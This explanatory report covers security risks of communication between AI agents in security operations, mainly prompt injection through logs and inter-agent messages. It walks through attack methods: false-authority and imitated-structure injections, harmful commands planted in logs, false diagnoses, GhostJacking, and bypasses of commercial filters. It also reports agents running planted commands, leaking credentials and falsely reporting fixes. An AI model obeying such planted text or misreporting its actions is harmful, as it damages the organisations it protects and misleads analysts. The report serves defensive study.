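# Security risks of communication between AI agents in cybersecurity operations

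## How AI agents in security teams pass information to one another

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team and systems that watch an organisation's computers for attacks and respond to them. Security teams now give part of this work to AI agents, which are language models that pursue a task over several steps and can use tools such as searches, databases or commands. Several agents that divide a task and exchange messages or shared files form a multi-agent system. People review little of what the agents exchange while it happens. These exchanges matter for security because the agents read material that attackers have written and have access to records that attackers want.

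### From telemetry to response

Work in a SOC starts from telemetry, which consists of the logs, alerts and other records that computers send in. For example, a laptop records the programs it starts, a mail service records logins, and a firewall records connections. Detection software checks these records and raises an alert when one matches a known attack or looks unusual.

*Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (Habibzadeh, Fevzi and Ebrahimi Atani, 2025) describes a tiered process for handling alerts. Junior analysts triage each alert by judging whether it is valid, how severe it is and what it could damage. They close the false alarms and pass the rest to senior colleagues for investigation. If the investigation confirms an attack, the next steps are to contain it, remove the intruder and restore the affected systems. Scripts called playbooks already automated some of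 that response before language models arrived.

*CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) describes security operations centres (SOCs) that receive tens of thousands of alerts a day. It cites one study in which false positives approach 99 per cent, and industry reports that put them at 40 to 45 per cent. These figures are too far apart for either to be treated as typical of SOCs, and the higher one comes from a study of analysts' perceptions, but at any of these rates junior analysts spend much of their day on false positives. *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (2026) links the resulting fatigue to staff turnover and to real incidents that analysts overlook. Hiring more analysts is a poor solution because Habibzadeh and colleagues cite estimates of 1.8 to 4 million unfilled security jobs worldwide, and labour already takes 80 per cent of the SOC budget.

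Triage also suits an agent better than an ordinary classifier. An analyst rarely settles an alert from the alert alone. They look something up, then use what they find to decide what to look up next. A language model with access to the logs can investigate in the same way and write down its reasons, which an analyst can check and overrule.

### CORTEX, a triage system made of several agents

Researchers at George Mason University and the firm Fluency Security built CORTEX, which splits the job among several agents. They argue that a single model performs poorly on noisy company data when it must interpret the logs, fetch the context and reach the verdict all at once, and that it leaves little for anyone to audit.

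An orchestrator, the agent or program that assigns work to other agents and collects their results, takes in the alert and runs the stages in order. A behaviour-analysis agent checks which detection rules the alert has triggered and selects a workflow, such as "new user created" or "impossible travel". It then sends the alert to the evidence-gathering agents for that workflow. Those agents follow a set playbook and query the company's systems through a small set of tools that return a user's directory record, device details, raw log entries or a prepared report. They send their findings to a coordinating agent, which compares them and applies the escalation policy. If any one workflow escalates, the whole alert counts as actionable. The coordinating agent then writes a report with a verdict, reasons, the accounts and addresses involved, and suggested follow-up questions.

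CORTEX had a false-positive rate of 14.2 per cent on Wei and colleagues' test set, against 24.9 per cent for a single agent with the same tools. But the median alert took 152 seconds instead of 45, and CORTEX processed 23,600 tokens (the word fragments in which models handle text) instead of 4,152, although tool calls rose only from 1.3 to 3.1. Wei and colleagues attribute most of the increase to messages between agents and bulkier tool output. Four of the paper's seven authors work for Fluency Security. The evaluation measured only accuracy and speed; Wei and colleagues name hostile input as a weakness but leave tests of it to future work.

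An invented example, loosely modelled on CORTEX's impossible-travel workflow, shows what information agents exchange when handling a routine alert. An employee in accounts logs in to the mail service from Lisbon at 09:10. At 09:35 the same account logs in from an address in Frankfurt, and the detection software raises an alert. The behaviour-analysis agent picks the impossible-travel workflow and passes on the account name and the two login times. The evidence-gathering agent retrieves the account's logins for the past eight hours, eleven rows in all, each with a time, an address, a city, an internet provider, a device name and a browser string (the text a browser uses to identify itself). It also fetches the employee's directory record, which includes a job title, a manager and a mobile number. It sends all of this to the coordinating agent, which works out that nobody could travel the 1,900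 kilometres in 25 minutes, but also that the Frankfurt address belongs to the company's own remote-access service and that both logins came from the same device. The coordinating agent closes the alert as suspicious but expected, and the analyst on shift sees a closed ticket with three lines of explanation.

Nothing went wrong here, but an agent received a mobile number it did not need. The browser string passed through two agents as evidence, although whoever is at the other end of the connection can set it to anything. No person approved the message that carried both the number and the string.

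### The channels, and who can see them

*LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reviews 100 papers and distinguishes three ways for agents to communicate: messages, shared memory, and delegation down a hierarchy. Working systems also use shared storage and, increasingly, standard protocols. These methods differ considerably in how much of the exchange a person could reconstruct afterwards.

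A direct message is the easiest to record because it has a sender, a recipient and a text. Whether a copy is kept depends on how the builders set up logging; CORTEX, for example, keeps every trace. Even then, it is usually the engineers maintaining the system who read the traces, when something breaks, while analysts read the final report.

When an orchestrator coordinates the agents, every assignment and result passes through it, which makes auditing easier. But worker agents often return only a summary and keep the underlying material in their own context, so a log kept only at the orchestrator records their conclusions without the supporting evidence.

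According to *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026), most multi-agent triage systems coordinate through one continuously updated context that every agent reads and writes. This shared memory is harder to follow than messages addressed to specific agents. An engineer who opens the context sees its present state, but can find out which agent wrote a given line, or which agents relied on it, only if the system keeps versions. CORTEX limits the problem by giving each alert a temporary context and disabling memory between alerts, to prevent leakage from one case to another.

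When agents share files or caches (earlier results stored for reuse), system administrators can read the storage logs to see which account opened or changed a file and when. The logs do not record what information an agent got from the file or, if several agents run under one account, which agent accessed it.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard by which agents reach tools and data sources, and sometimes other agents. CORTEX uses it for both. By the count of the Model Context Protocol (2026) project, developers download its main software kits close to half a billion times a month. In an MCP call the agent's software names a tool and supplies arguments, and a server returns a result. The version of 28 July 2026 changed what an outside observer can see of this, in both directions:

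- It removed sessions, so each request now stands alone. A server that needs continuity hands the model an identifier, which the model passes back in later calls. The Model Context Protocol project's notes on the release candidate recommend this because the state becomes visible to the model. It also means that the link between two calls now sits in text that the model handles.
- It put the tool's name in a header, so that a gateway can route or refuse a call without opening it. A gateway that stops at the header records that an agent used "search", and misses what the agent searched for and what came back.
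- It deprecated the protocol's own logging feature in favour of outside tools, while fixing the labels that let one trace follow a request from the first application to the last server. An organisation that sets up tracing can get a better record than before. One that does not will get little from the protocol itself.

Agent2Agent (A2A) is an open protocol that agents use to find one another and exchange tasks and messages. Google published it in April 2025, version 1.0 followed in March 2026, and the Agentic AI Foundation now hosts it alongside MCP. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) reduces the protocol to four objects: an agent card, which lists what an agent can do and how to reach it; a task; a message; and an artifact, which is the task's output. The protocol treats the other agent as opaque. If a SOC's triage agent delegates a suspicious file to a vendor's agent, the SOC sees the card, the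 task's progress and the answer, but not the vendor agent's tools, memory or plan. Any record of how that agent handled the file belongs to the vendor.

In the guide's second part, Ghumare reports developers' complaints that one request may cross from an A2A agent into several MCP servers, that each layer keeps its own records, and that tracing is optional in the software kits. Google's *A2A Extensions* describes an add-on, also separate from the core protocol, that logs the sequence of steps an agent takes. Teams can therefore keep a full record, but they have to install the tools at every layer and read the results.

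### Why text can act as an instruction

In an indirect prompt injection, someone places text in material an agent reads, and the agent follows that text as an instruction. David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a language model to score CVs in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. An applicant hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it, which requires no access to the recruiter's system.

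SQL injection is a similar problem in older software. An attacker types part of a database command into a web form, and the database runs it. Programmers solved this by sending the command and the user's input separately, so that the database never treats input as a command. A language model has no such separation. It receives the operator's instructions, the alert, the log rows and a message from another agent as one run of text, and predicts the next token from all of it. Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM agents security duality*, describe this as a single mixed context with no built-in, verifiable notion of which parts have authority.

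Developers can use delimiters and role labels to mark which parts of an agent's input are instructions and which are data. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes these markers as useful but not a hard security boundary. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that prompt injection cannot be perfectly prevented in models that represent instructions and data in the same space without enforced separation. Experiments are still needed to show how often injection succeeds in practice. Even with separation, an agent that obeyed no foreign instructions could still act wrongly on false data, as *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out.

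This weakness is a particular problem in a SOC because collecting hostile text is part of a SOC's work, while most applications encounter it only occasionally. The alert records in the CORTEX dataset include command lines, file names, host names and browser details, and an intruder can choose the wording of many of these. In one CORTEX workflow, an agent reads the code that triggered the alert to judge whether it is malicious. A SOC can't easily filter out suspicious text, because its agents need to examine that text as evidence.

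Standard advice on limiting a model's privileges also fits security triage badly. David C passes on a rule from Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that while a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. This is sensible for an agent that sorts public enquiries, but a triage agent reading an intruder's command line would drop to the intruder's privileges and could no longer look up the logs it needs to investigate the intruder. Splitting the reading and the lookup between two agents helps only if the message between them is checked as carefully as the original log.

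That message crosses a trust boundary, a point where information passes from a less trusted source to a more trusted one and should be checked. In the Lisbon case, the first boundary is easy to spot because the browser string enters from outside the system. The second is between the evidence-gathering agent and the coordinating agent, where the same string arrives from inside the system under the name of an approved sender. Xu and colleagues include messages between agents, logs and tool outputs among the inputs whose authenticity agents fail to verify.

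### What security review covers

Before an organisation allows a system, connection or action, it carries out a security review, which consists of approval, access control, data-loss checks and human sign-off. Reviewers mostly work on one item at a time, asking questions such as whether an account may read login records, whether a connection uses encryption, and who must agree before anyone takes a server offline.

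The A2A project's guidance for companies, *Enterprise-Ready Features for A2A Agents*, written for the 2025 version of the protocol, requires encryption and the authentication of every incoming request. It recommends granting only the permissions needed, keeping audit trails, and leaving unnecessary sensitive data out of messages. It leaves each agent's developer to decide who may do what. The request header, not the message itself, carries the sender's identity. The receiving agent can therefore verify which system sent a message, but this check doesn't establish where the content originated.

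Reviewers cannot examine agents' messages in advance, because agents compose them as they work and, in looser designs, also choose the recipient. According to a post from the Agentic AI Foundation on a product called Buzz, A2A's main benefit is that an agent's capabilities arrive as data at run time, so a customer can add an agent without the developers shipping new code. In many companies, new code triggers a review, so an agent added this way may not get one. A2A lets an agent's owner sign its card, but the signature shows only that nobody has altered the card. Ghumare stresses that whether to trust the owner with the work is a separate decision.

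The combined access of a chain of agents, meaning everything they can read or do together, may exceed what the organisation approved for any one of them. For example, suppose one agent is allowed to read employee records and another is allowed to query an outside reputation service. Each permission is reasonable on its own, but once the two agents can message each other, data from the employee records can reach the outside service by a route that no reviewer has approved.

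Designers can avoid these problems. CORTEX, for example, has fixed stages, a short list of tools and complete logs, and a reviewer could check its communication routes before deployment. The pipeline in *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* is also more tightly defined than a fully autonomous agent. The more freedom agents have over whom they contact and what they send, the less prior approval covers. Nie and colleagues conclude that researchers can build security agents that act, but have not yet built ones with firm limits on their powers and records that an outsider could audit. They reviewed research published up to March 2026, so their conclusion is better supported for published designs than for commercial products.

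Communication between agents creates three risks. Agents can bypass the review an organisation relies on by sending data or triggering actions along routes that nobody approved. An agent can over-expose information by passing on more than the receiving agent needs for its task. Hostile text from outside, such as a doctored log entry, can also spread from the agent that first reads it to others with more access.

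## What threat models say can go wrong

A threat model is a written analysis of who might attack a system, where they could get in and what damage could follow. Because analysts reason from the system's design, a threat model can cover weaknesses that have not yet caused an incident. Published threat models for groups of agents range from a ranked list for practitioners to a review of 197 research works.

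### Forged messages and false alarms

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a non-profit that publishes lists of common weaknesses, which many security programmes use as a baseline. It spent more than a year on its Top 10 for Agentic Applications (OWASP, 2025), with over 100 contributors and a review board that included people from the US standards agency NIST and the Alan Turing Institute. Two of the ten entries directly concern communication between agents.

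ASI07, insecure inter-agent communication, covers messages that an attacker forges, intercepts or alters because the agents do not properly check who sent a message or whether it has changed on the way. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a set of slides by the list's co-lead, gives the example of an attacker who registers a fake agent under a copy of a real agent's description. Other agents accept it as genuine and send it privileged instructions, which the attacker can then read or change. Encryption and proof of identity would prevent much of this, but they would not have helped in the Lisbon case, where an approved agent passed on the browser string. Sotiropoulos's definition also mentions "semantic validation", a check on what the message means, which is much harder to build.

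ASI08, cascading failures, covers a single fault that spreads from agent to agent. OWASP, as quoted by the security vendor Adversa AI, focuses on "the propagation and amplification of faults rather than their origin", so an honest mistake counts as much as an attack. In Sotiropoulos's example from cyber defence, a detection agent mistakes harmless traffic for the start of a coordinated attack. The agents downstream treat its alert as authoritative, and their playbooks shut down services and cut off parts of the network, so the organisation causes its own outage with no attacker involved.

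The public evidence for these two entries is thin. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, the launch post by Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, names a known exploit or failure for six of the ten risks. For ASI07 it says only that spoofed messages "misdirected entire clusters", and for ASI08 only that false signals cascaded through automated pipelines. It also says that none of the ten risks is theoretical, which may be true, but readers can't check this for the two entries most relevant here because the post names no case for either.

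### Approved agents and unapproved routes

A system of agents can be unacceptable even if each agent is acceptable on its own. In a hypothetical example, a security operations center (SOC) runs three agents that a reviewer has looked at separately.

| Agent | What it may do | Why the reviewer approved it |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket agent | Read support tickets, including those from suppliers | It cannot reach company records or send anything outside |
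| Endpoint agent | Read records of users, programs and files on company laptops | It has no contact with outsiders |
| Mail agent | Reply to anyone who has opened a ticket | It has no access to company records |

A supplier opens a ticket about a failed connection and asks what was running on a certain laptop at the time. The ticket agent asks the endpoint agent, which returns the laptop's records for that morning. The ticket agent passes them to the mail agent, which sends them to the supplier. Endpoint records have now left the company, whether the supplier is honest or an intruder looking for a way in, although no agent exceeded its permissions. The reviewer had approved each agent because it lacked a capability needed to leak the records, but another agent supplied that capability.

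The reviewer could have caught this by examining the routes as well as the agents, but the number of routes grows quickly with the number of agents. Ten agents that can all message one another have 90 one-way links and 720 possible routes through three different agents. Fixed stages, as in CORTEX, rule out most of these routes.

An agent can also gain permissions through another agent. The Coalition for Secure AI's *The Future of Agentic Security* (2026) describes an agent with read-only access that asks a second agent, in plain English, to write a code change. If the second agent complies, the first has in effect gained write access. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program with more privileges acts on behalf of a party with fewer.

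The Coalition, an industry group, bases its analysis on a composite story. A service fails at 2 a.m., and an on-call agent reads the logs, opens a chat channel, gets a fix from a coding agent and asks a search agent who owns the code. Ten minutes later, an engineer wakes up to a finished change that needs only approval. The Coalition writes that some of the most advanced companies already work this way, but it names none and reports no measurements. Its paper is best read as informed reasoning by people who build and defend such systems.

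In the story, the coding agent cannot deploy its own fix, so a human still has to sign off. The Coalition worries that the engineer will mistake being able to read the chat for being in control. A tired engineer may only skim a summary, and if the orchestrator has spread the work over several channels, the engineer sees only part of the exchange. A compromised orchestrator could also tell one agent that a human had approved something when nobody had.

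Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) give the most systematic account of how such failures arise in *SoK: When Safe Agents Fail Together*. They searched security and AI venues and followed citations in both directions. They base their main synthesis on 115 works that were peer reviewed or had at least ten citations, and use another 82 mostly to show where the field is heading. For each attack, they record where the attacker starts, which exchanges between agents the attack crosses, and what fails. In one case, trusted agents relay text from outside the system to an agent that can run code or send email. The system is allowed to read the text, the intermediate task looks reasonable, and the last agent acts on a request from a legitimate sender. The violation becomes visible only when someone traces the request's origin and authority along the whole route. Agents often lose that information, for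 example when a summary leaves out who wrote the original text.

### Two problems without a known solution

The Coalition highlights two problems for which it knows of no proven remedy. One is how to authorise requests according to their meaning. Ordinary access control can decide whether an account may read a record, but not whether "send me whatever is relevant about this laptop" is a proper request from the ticket agent. The Coalition grants that an access rule could in principle consider a request's purpose, but nobody can yet reliably establish that purpose from free text. A second language model could judge the purpose, but it would have to read the same text and might be fooled in the same way.

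The other is disclosure by inference, which the Coalition calls the semantic mosaic effect. Many data-loss tools look for recognisable patterns, such as card numbers, so they can miss a secret that an agent paraphrases. Several agents can also reveal a secret jointly. Suppose one agent mentions that the finance director's laptop is offline, another that the forensics team has booked the afternoon, and another that the legal department has opened a file. A recipient of all three messages can guess that the company is investigating its finance director, though no message contains that fact. Yang and colleagues cite research in which individually permitted views of data revealed protected information when combined. Other researchers have measured leakage through agents' internal messages.

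Actions can combine in the same way. An agent, or an attacker steering one, can divide a forbidden task into small requests that each look innocent. To detect the task, a monitor would have to connect the requests across agents, tools and time, and the Coalition writes that existing monitoring cannot do this.

### How far a bad instruction can travel

If each hand-off between agents passes on a bad instruction with probability *p*, independently of the others, the instruction survives *n* hand-offs with probability *p*ⁿ. To illustrate with made-up values, the instruction survives three hand-offs 12.5 per cent of the time if *p* is 0.5, and five hand-offs 59 per cent of the time if *p* is 0.9.

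In a single chain, then, the instruction tends to die out. Branching can reverse this. If each agent writes to *k* others, the expected number of agents that the instruction reaches at step *n* is (*kp*)ⁿ:

- With *k* = 3 and *p* = 0.5, *kp* is 1.5, and the expected number at the fifth step is 7.6.
- With *k* = 3 and *p* = 0.3, *kp* is 0.9, and the expected number at the fifth step is 0.6.

The expected number grows when *kp* is above 1 and shrinks when *kp* is below 1. A designer can therefore limit spread by cutting links between agents, even if the model gets no better at resisting bad instructions. The formula assumes that every message reaches a new agent, so in a small system it soon overstates the number affected.

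The assumption of independence is doubtful. Yang and colleagues point out that agents with a shared model, prompt or source of evidence may behave alike. In the extreme case where half of all bad instructions fool every agent and the other half fool none, any single hand-off still has *p* = 0.5, but an instruction gets past three hand-offs half the time instead of one time in eight. With three recipients per agent, the expected number of agents fooled at the fifth step rises from 7.6 to about 122.

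Shared memory also complicates the simple picture, because agents may read a stored instruction more than once. If they read it ten times and each reading independently has a 10 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 65 per cent. Other features of real systems lower the risk. A summary may drop the instruction, or the agent with the most dangerous tools may have the strictest checks. So nobody can calculate the spread in a real system from a single value of *p*. Experimenters have measured it directly in test systems, and according to Yang and colleagues the layout of the links affects how far an attack reaches.

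### Whether these are old problems under new names

Arguably, none of these problems is new. ASI07 is largely a matter of missing authentication, the confused deputy is a classic access-control fault, and the endpoint records leaked because the system accepted unchecked input and had more privilege than it needed. The Coalition acknowledges that even the "mosaic" comes from intelligence analysis.

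The objection is right about the causes, so old remedies still work in many places. In the ticket example, the company could restrict the mail agent to a few standard replies. The endpoint records would then stay inside the company whatever the agents said to one another, and nobody would have to judge what their messages meant.

Other remedies don't transfer well to AI agents. Language models have no equivalent of the fix for SQL injection. A standard fix for the confused deputy problem is to limit the deputy to the requester's permissions. The Coalition recommends this for its search agent, but warns that mapping a person's permissions onto an agent that moves through several systems is error-prone and lacks standard protocols. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) argues more broadly that interacting agents create threats that existing security frameworks don't cover, partly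 because agents often communicate in free-form language, whereas older distributed systems used rigidly defined interfaces.

Yang and colleagues propose checking whether each attack depends on interaction between agents by running the same attack against a single agent and comparing the results. If the result is the same, the group has inherited an old weakness. If the attack does more damage in the group, or works only there, the interaction matters. They examined 44 works that evaluate the security of multi-agent systems and found 21 where this comparison would make sense, but only six of those included it. The other 15 show that an attack works on a group of agents, but not that it needs the group. The evidence for a new weakness is stronger where researchers did run controls, as in one study of prompt fragments that tested each fragment alone and then in combination. Yang and colleagues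 add that interaction does not always make a system less secure.

### Frequency and size of harm

A threat model can show that a route exists but not how often anyone uses it, and the number of threats listed is little guide to that. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) lists 193 threats, drawn from about 1,700 candidates that a generative model proposed and an expert in agent systems reviewed. The paper scores 16 security frameworks against this list and ranks OWASP's work on agents first, with 65.3 per cent coverage. That figure measures how well one list matches another, and it is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that no framework covers most of any single category.

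Expert opinion and incident records can differ widely. For the 2026 edition of its separate list for applications built on language models, OWASP (2026) tested its experts' ranking against thousands of real incidents. Cyber Security News reports that there were 7,714 incidents, 6,639 of them detailed enough to classify, and that practitioners' votes counted for roughly 75 per cent of the ranking and incidents for 25 per cent. Prompt injection came first, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that it would not have made the top ten on incident counts alone. OWASP's explanation is that security teams work hard to stop prompt injection, so few clean cases reach a public database. This is plausible, but the count would also be low if the experts had overrated the danger.

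Yang and colleagues warn that a weakness shown in a benchmark may be rare in deployed systems. Thirteen of the 44 evaluations they examined calculate an attack success rate, but the rates count different events, so averaging them would not give a meaningful general figure. Forty-two of the 44 keep the same set of agents throughout, so they don't cover systems where agents join and leave.

A general threat model does not contain the details that determine the size of the harm. Sotiropoulos's false-alarm cascade could disable a test server for a few minutes or payments for a day, depending on what the playbooks are allowed to switch off and how soon a person can stop them.

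## Experiments with hostile text in logs and alerts

A hostile instruction can spread through a group of agents only if it fools the first agent that reads it. Researchers have measured how often that happens, mostly by planting text in log records and giving the records to a model.

An attacker can plant hostile text in logs without breaking in. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) lists web addresses, browser strings, domain names and user names from login attempts among the fields that outsiders write and the defender's software stores. Blocked requests and failed logins also leave records, so the text can reach the logs even when every other defence has worked.

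### False verdicts and misleading summaries

Pandey and Bhujang gave gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, three jobs that a junior analyst might do: label a log entry, summarise it, and recommend a response. Each test condition used 200 artificial logs. Of these, 120 recorded attacks such as SQL injection or password guessing, and each of the 120 had hostile text in one field. The other 80 were harmless. The hostile text took four forms:

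- a direct order to ignore earlier instructions;
- a false claim of authority, as if a senior member of the SOC had already cleared the entry;
- an imitation of the log's own structure, with a forged verdict inside it;
- an instruction dressed up as encoded data.

Crossing the three jobs with these four forms and four levels of defence gave 48 conditions.

In the log-labelling task, direct orders and fake encoding never made gpt-4o-mini label a malicious log benign. False claims of authority did so for 68 per cent of the malicious logs when the model was undefended. The two failed methods serve as a rough control, showing that the model could recognise the attacks and that the false claims changed its labels.

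The basic defence wrapped each field in labels and told the model that the contents were untrusted data. Pandey and Bhujang then added either a filter that removed suspicious keywords or a rule that forced the model's output into a fixed form. The table gives the share of malicious logs on which the two more effective kinds of hostile text succeeded.

| Job | Hostile text | No defence | Field labels | Labels and keyword filter | Labels and fixed answers |
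|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | False authority | 68% | 15% | 22% | 33% |
| Label | Imitated structure | 17% | 17% | 22% | 16% |
| Summarise | False authority | 49% | 44% | 35% | 24% |
| Summarise | Imitated structure | 96% | 75% | 27% | 38% |
| Recommend | False authority | 34% | 11% | 21% | 20% |
| Recommend | Imitated structure | 39% | 37% | 8% | 10% |

Some defences made attacks more successful. Field labels cut the success rate of false-authority attacks from 68 to 15 per cent, but adding fixed answers raised it to 33 per cent. The margin of error is 7 to 9 percentage points, so that rise is probably not noise, though the rise to 22 per cent under the keyword filter may be. Pandey and Bhujang suggest that a forced choice gives the false claim more weight, but this is a guess because no condition isolates the effect.

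The overall average success rate of the hostile text falls from 26.6 per cent without defences to 11.8 per cent with fixed answers. However, half of the conditions in that average used two kinds of text that rarely or never worked even without defences. For the two kinds in the table, the average falls from about 50 per cent to between 22 and 24 per cent, and the keyword filter works as well as fixed answers.

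Summaries, which agents commonly send one another, were the most vulnerable to attack. When imitated structure succeeded against a summary, the model usually left out the attack or played it down instead of calling the log benign outright. A monitor that looks for false "benign" labels would have missed nearly all of these cases.

A summary can contain false facts as well as omissions. A consultant at SpiderLabs, the research team of the security company LevelBlue, attempted a login on a Windows machine with hostile text in the name fields, then gave the failed-login record to an unnamed model with a short prompt asking for a summary. The summary gave the wrong workstation and source address and did not mention the change. An analyst who trusted it would have examined a payroll computer while the attacker continued elsewhere. This single output shows that the trick can work, but not how often.

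The consultant reported to Microsoft that Windows had recorded far more text in the two fields than the documented limit of 20 characters. Microsoft's security response centre told LevelBlue that the issue did not meet the threshold for immediate servicing. A shorter field would have left less room for the hostile text, but an attacker can write to many other fields.

### Commands taken from logs

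An agent with tools can do more damage than a model that only writes. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested agents that debug cloud systems. This is operations work, but the agents read the same kinds of records as a SOC. The benchmark has 42 items stored as real Amazon cloud resources. In 32 of them, the log contains a harmful command presented as a repair, and the other ten record ordinary errors. Shah ran eight models five times on each item, for 160 attack trials per model under each set of instructions. The test software intercepted every command, so nothing harmful ran.

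In the main condition, the agent's instructions allowed it to run commands to investigate and fix problems. The passive condition added an instruction to report its findings and not carry out any fixes. The first two columns of figures below count trials in which the model's first dangerous command matched the planted one word for word. The last two count trials in the main condition with any dangerous command.

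| Model | Planted command, main condition | Planted command, told not to fix | Any dangerous command, hostile logs | Any dangerous command, harmless logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 30.0% | 99.4% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 1.9% | 88.1% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 0% | 62.5% | 2% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 0.6% | 41.2% | 0% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 0% | 57.5% | 4% |
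| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 0% | 42.5% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 0.6% | 15.6% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 19.4% | 0% |

The last column makes the models harder to compare. Llama issued dangerous commands in 44 per cent of trials with harmless logs, so part of its poor result comes from a general tendency to run whatever it reads. Opus 4.6 was no more likely to issue a dangerous command with hostile logs than with harmless ones, although some of its commands in the hostile trials came from the attacker. Sonnet 4.6 never ran a planted command, but hostile logs led it to issue dangerous commands of its own in about a fifth of trials.

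Flagging an attack did not reliably prevent harm. Sonnet flagged the planted text in 72 per cent of trials and Opus in 80 per cent, but both still issued some dangerous commands. In one case Gemini removed a suspicious web address from a planted command and then tried to run the rest, which would have changed a production setting. Devstral's stated justification for a planted command was that "the resolution is documented in the logs".

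Telling the agent not to carry out fixes was the most effective measure that Shah tested, but it also removes the reason for giving the agent tools to make fixes. An agent that isn't allowed to act still writes a report, which could recommend the attacker's planted fix to a person or another agent. Shah counted commands and did not score the reports.

The size of the risk also depends on what the attacker wants. If an intrusion leaves ten log entries, one "malicious" label may be enough to raise the alarm. In that case, if each entry has an independent 68 per cent chance of passing as benign, the attacker hides all ten only 2 per cent of the time. An attacker who wants the agent to run a command needs only one success. At Opus 4.6's rate of 8.8 per cent, at least one of ten independent attempts would succeed 60 per cent of the time. Real attempts would not be fully independent, but a low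 success rate per attempt is much less reassuring when the agent can act.

### False diagnoses

Planted text can also mislead an agent by suggesting a wrong answer to its existing task. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, in *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*, a paper for the 2026 USENIX Security conference, studied agents that diagnose faults in IT systems. Their automated attacker caused errors through an application's public interface, so that the logs recorded a false explanation of the fault and a harmful remedy.

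The researchers tested this on three applications, with two agent designs, two models and three harmful remedies, such as going back to a software version with known flaws. They ran each combination five times, for a total of 180 trials. On average, the agent adopted the harmful remedy in 90 per cent of trials. A separate model judged whether the agent's answer matched the attacker's aim, and the researchers found no errors in the 20 judgements they checked by hand.

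Attacks succeeded 96 per cent of the time against GPT-4o and 84 per cent against the newer GPT-4.1. The application affected the success rate about as much as the model did. The rate was lowest, at 82 per cent, on a hotel-booking system where the attacker could insert text only in recorded web addresses, because the encoding of those addresses often garbled the text.

Pasquini and colleagues then replaced the false diagnosis with ten standard prompt injections, in the setting that had been easiest to attack. Every attempt failed, and in just over half the agent identified the text as malicious. In other work, gpt-4o-mini also ignored direct orders when labelling logs. In LogJack, GPT-4o resisted a crude instruction in all five trials but followed one that cited a plausible internal procedure in all five. A security team that tests its agents only with crude instructions will therefore get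 misleadingly good results.

### Filters, and removing the attacker's words

Commercial filters scan text for prompt injection before or after a model reads it. Shah tested several filters on LogJack's 32 hostile items. Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield flagged one, Google's Model Armor flagged none, and an open-source classifier from ProtectAI flagged one and also raised a false alarm on a harmless item. Amazon's filter checked none of them because it does not inspect the results of an agent's tools. (Shah works for Amazon but did the study independently.) The filters caught the same text when Shah removed the surrounding log, which suggests that the log format kept them from detecting it. Checks on the agent's proposed commands caught some of the attacks.

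Shah reported the result to Google, which replied that such bypasses were "not in scope, regardless of how serious, creative, or easy the exploit is". Shah also filed a report with Microsoft. Pasquini and colleagues found that their false diagnoses also consistently got past Microsoft's filter and two others.

Removing the attacker's text worked better than trying to recognise it. Pasquini and colleagues built AIOpsShield, which first sends harmless marker text through an application's public entry points and finds where it appears in the telemetry. In operation, it replaces outsiders' text in those places with neutral labels such as "User#12", always using the same label for the same text. When they repeated their attacks with the tool in place, none succeeded, and the agents did their ordinary work about as well as before. They did not test an attacker who knew about the tool and looked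 for a field it had missed.

AIOpsShield relies on the fact that an agent repairing a web server rarely needs to know what a visitor typed, but agents in a SOC often do. In the Lisbon case, labels would have been enough because the coordinating agent only had to know that both logins came from the same device. However, an agent cannot judge a suspicious command line from a label. The paper's most successful defence therefore probably transfers to security work less well than the paper's attack does.

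### Demonstrations on shipped tools

Tenet Security, an Israeli start-up, presented an attack it calls GhostJacking at the DEF CON security conference on 9 August 2026. The attack used records from widely used services: Cloudflare, which protects websites, and Datadog and Sentry, which collect logs and error reports. According to SecurityWeek's *'Ghostjacking' Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad*, Cloudflare's firewall blocked a hostile request and logged it word for word. When an analyst asked an AI agent to review the event, the agent redirected the organisation's domain to the attacker and reported the problem as solved. A false Datadog alert led Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to run code and send out cloud credentials.

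Tenet says the Cloudflare attack succeeded nine times out of ten against Claude Code. SC Media's *'GhostJacking' attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections* identifies the model as Sonnet 4.6. Without the number of trials, readers can't tell how precise that rate is.

The number of organisations at risk is also uncertain. Infosecurity Magazine's *"Ghostjacking" Exploits AI Agents' Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* (2026) describes half of Fortune 500 companies as vulnerable. But its figures, 42 per cent for Cloudflare and 48 per cent for Datadog, include all companies that use the services, whether or not an agent reads their logs. In a narrower count reported by SC Media, Tenet found at least 48 organisations with a potentially susceptible Cloudflare set-up, six of them confirmed members of the Fortune 500.

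Tenet reported its findings to the three companies in June. It says they fixed what they could but acknowledge that they cannot fix the underlying weakness on their side. PointGuard AI's *GhostJacking Turns Trusted Security Alerts Into Agent Commands* (2026) notes that all the reported attacks were laboratory tests.

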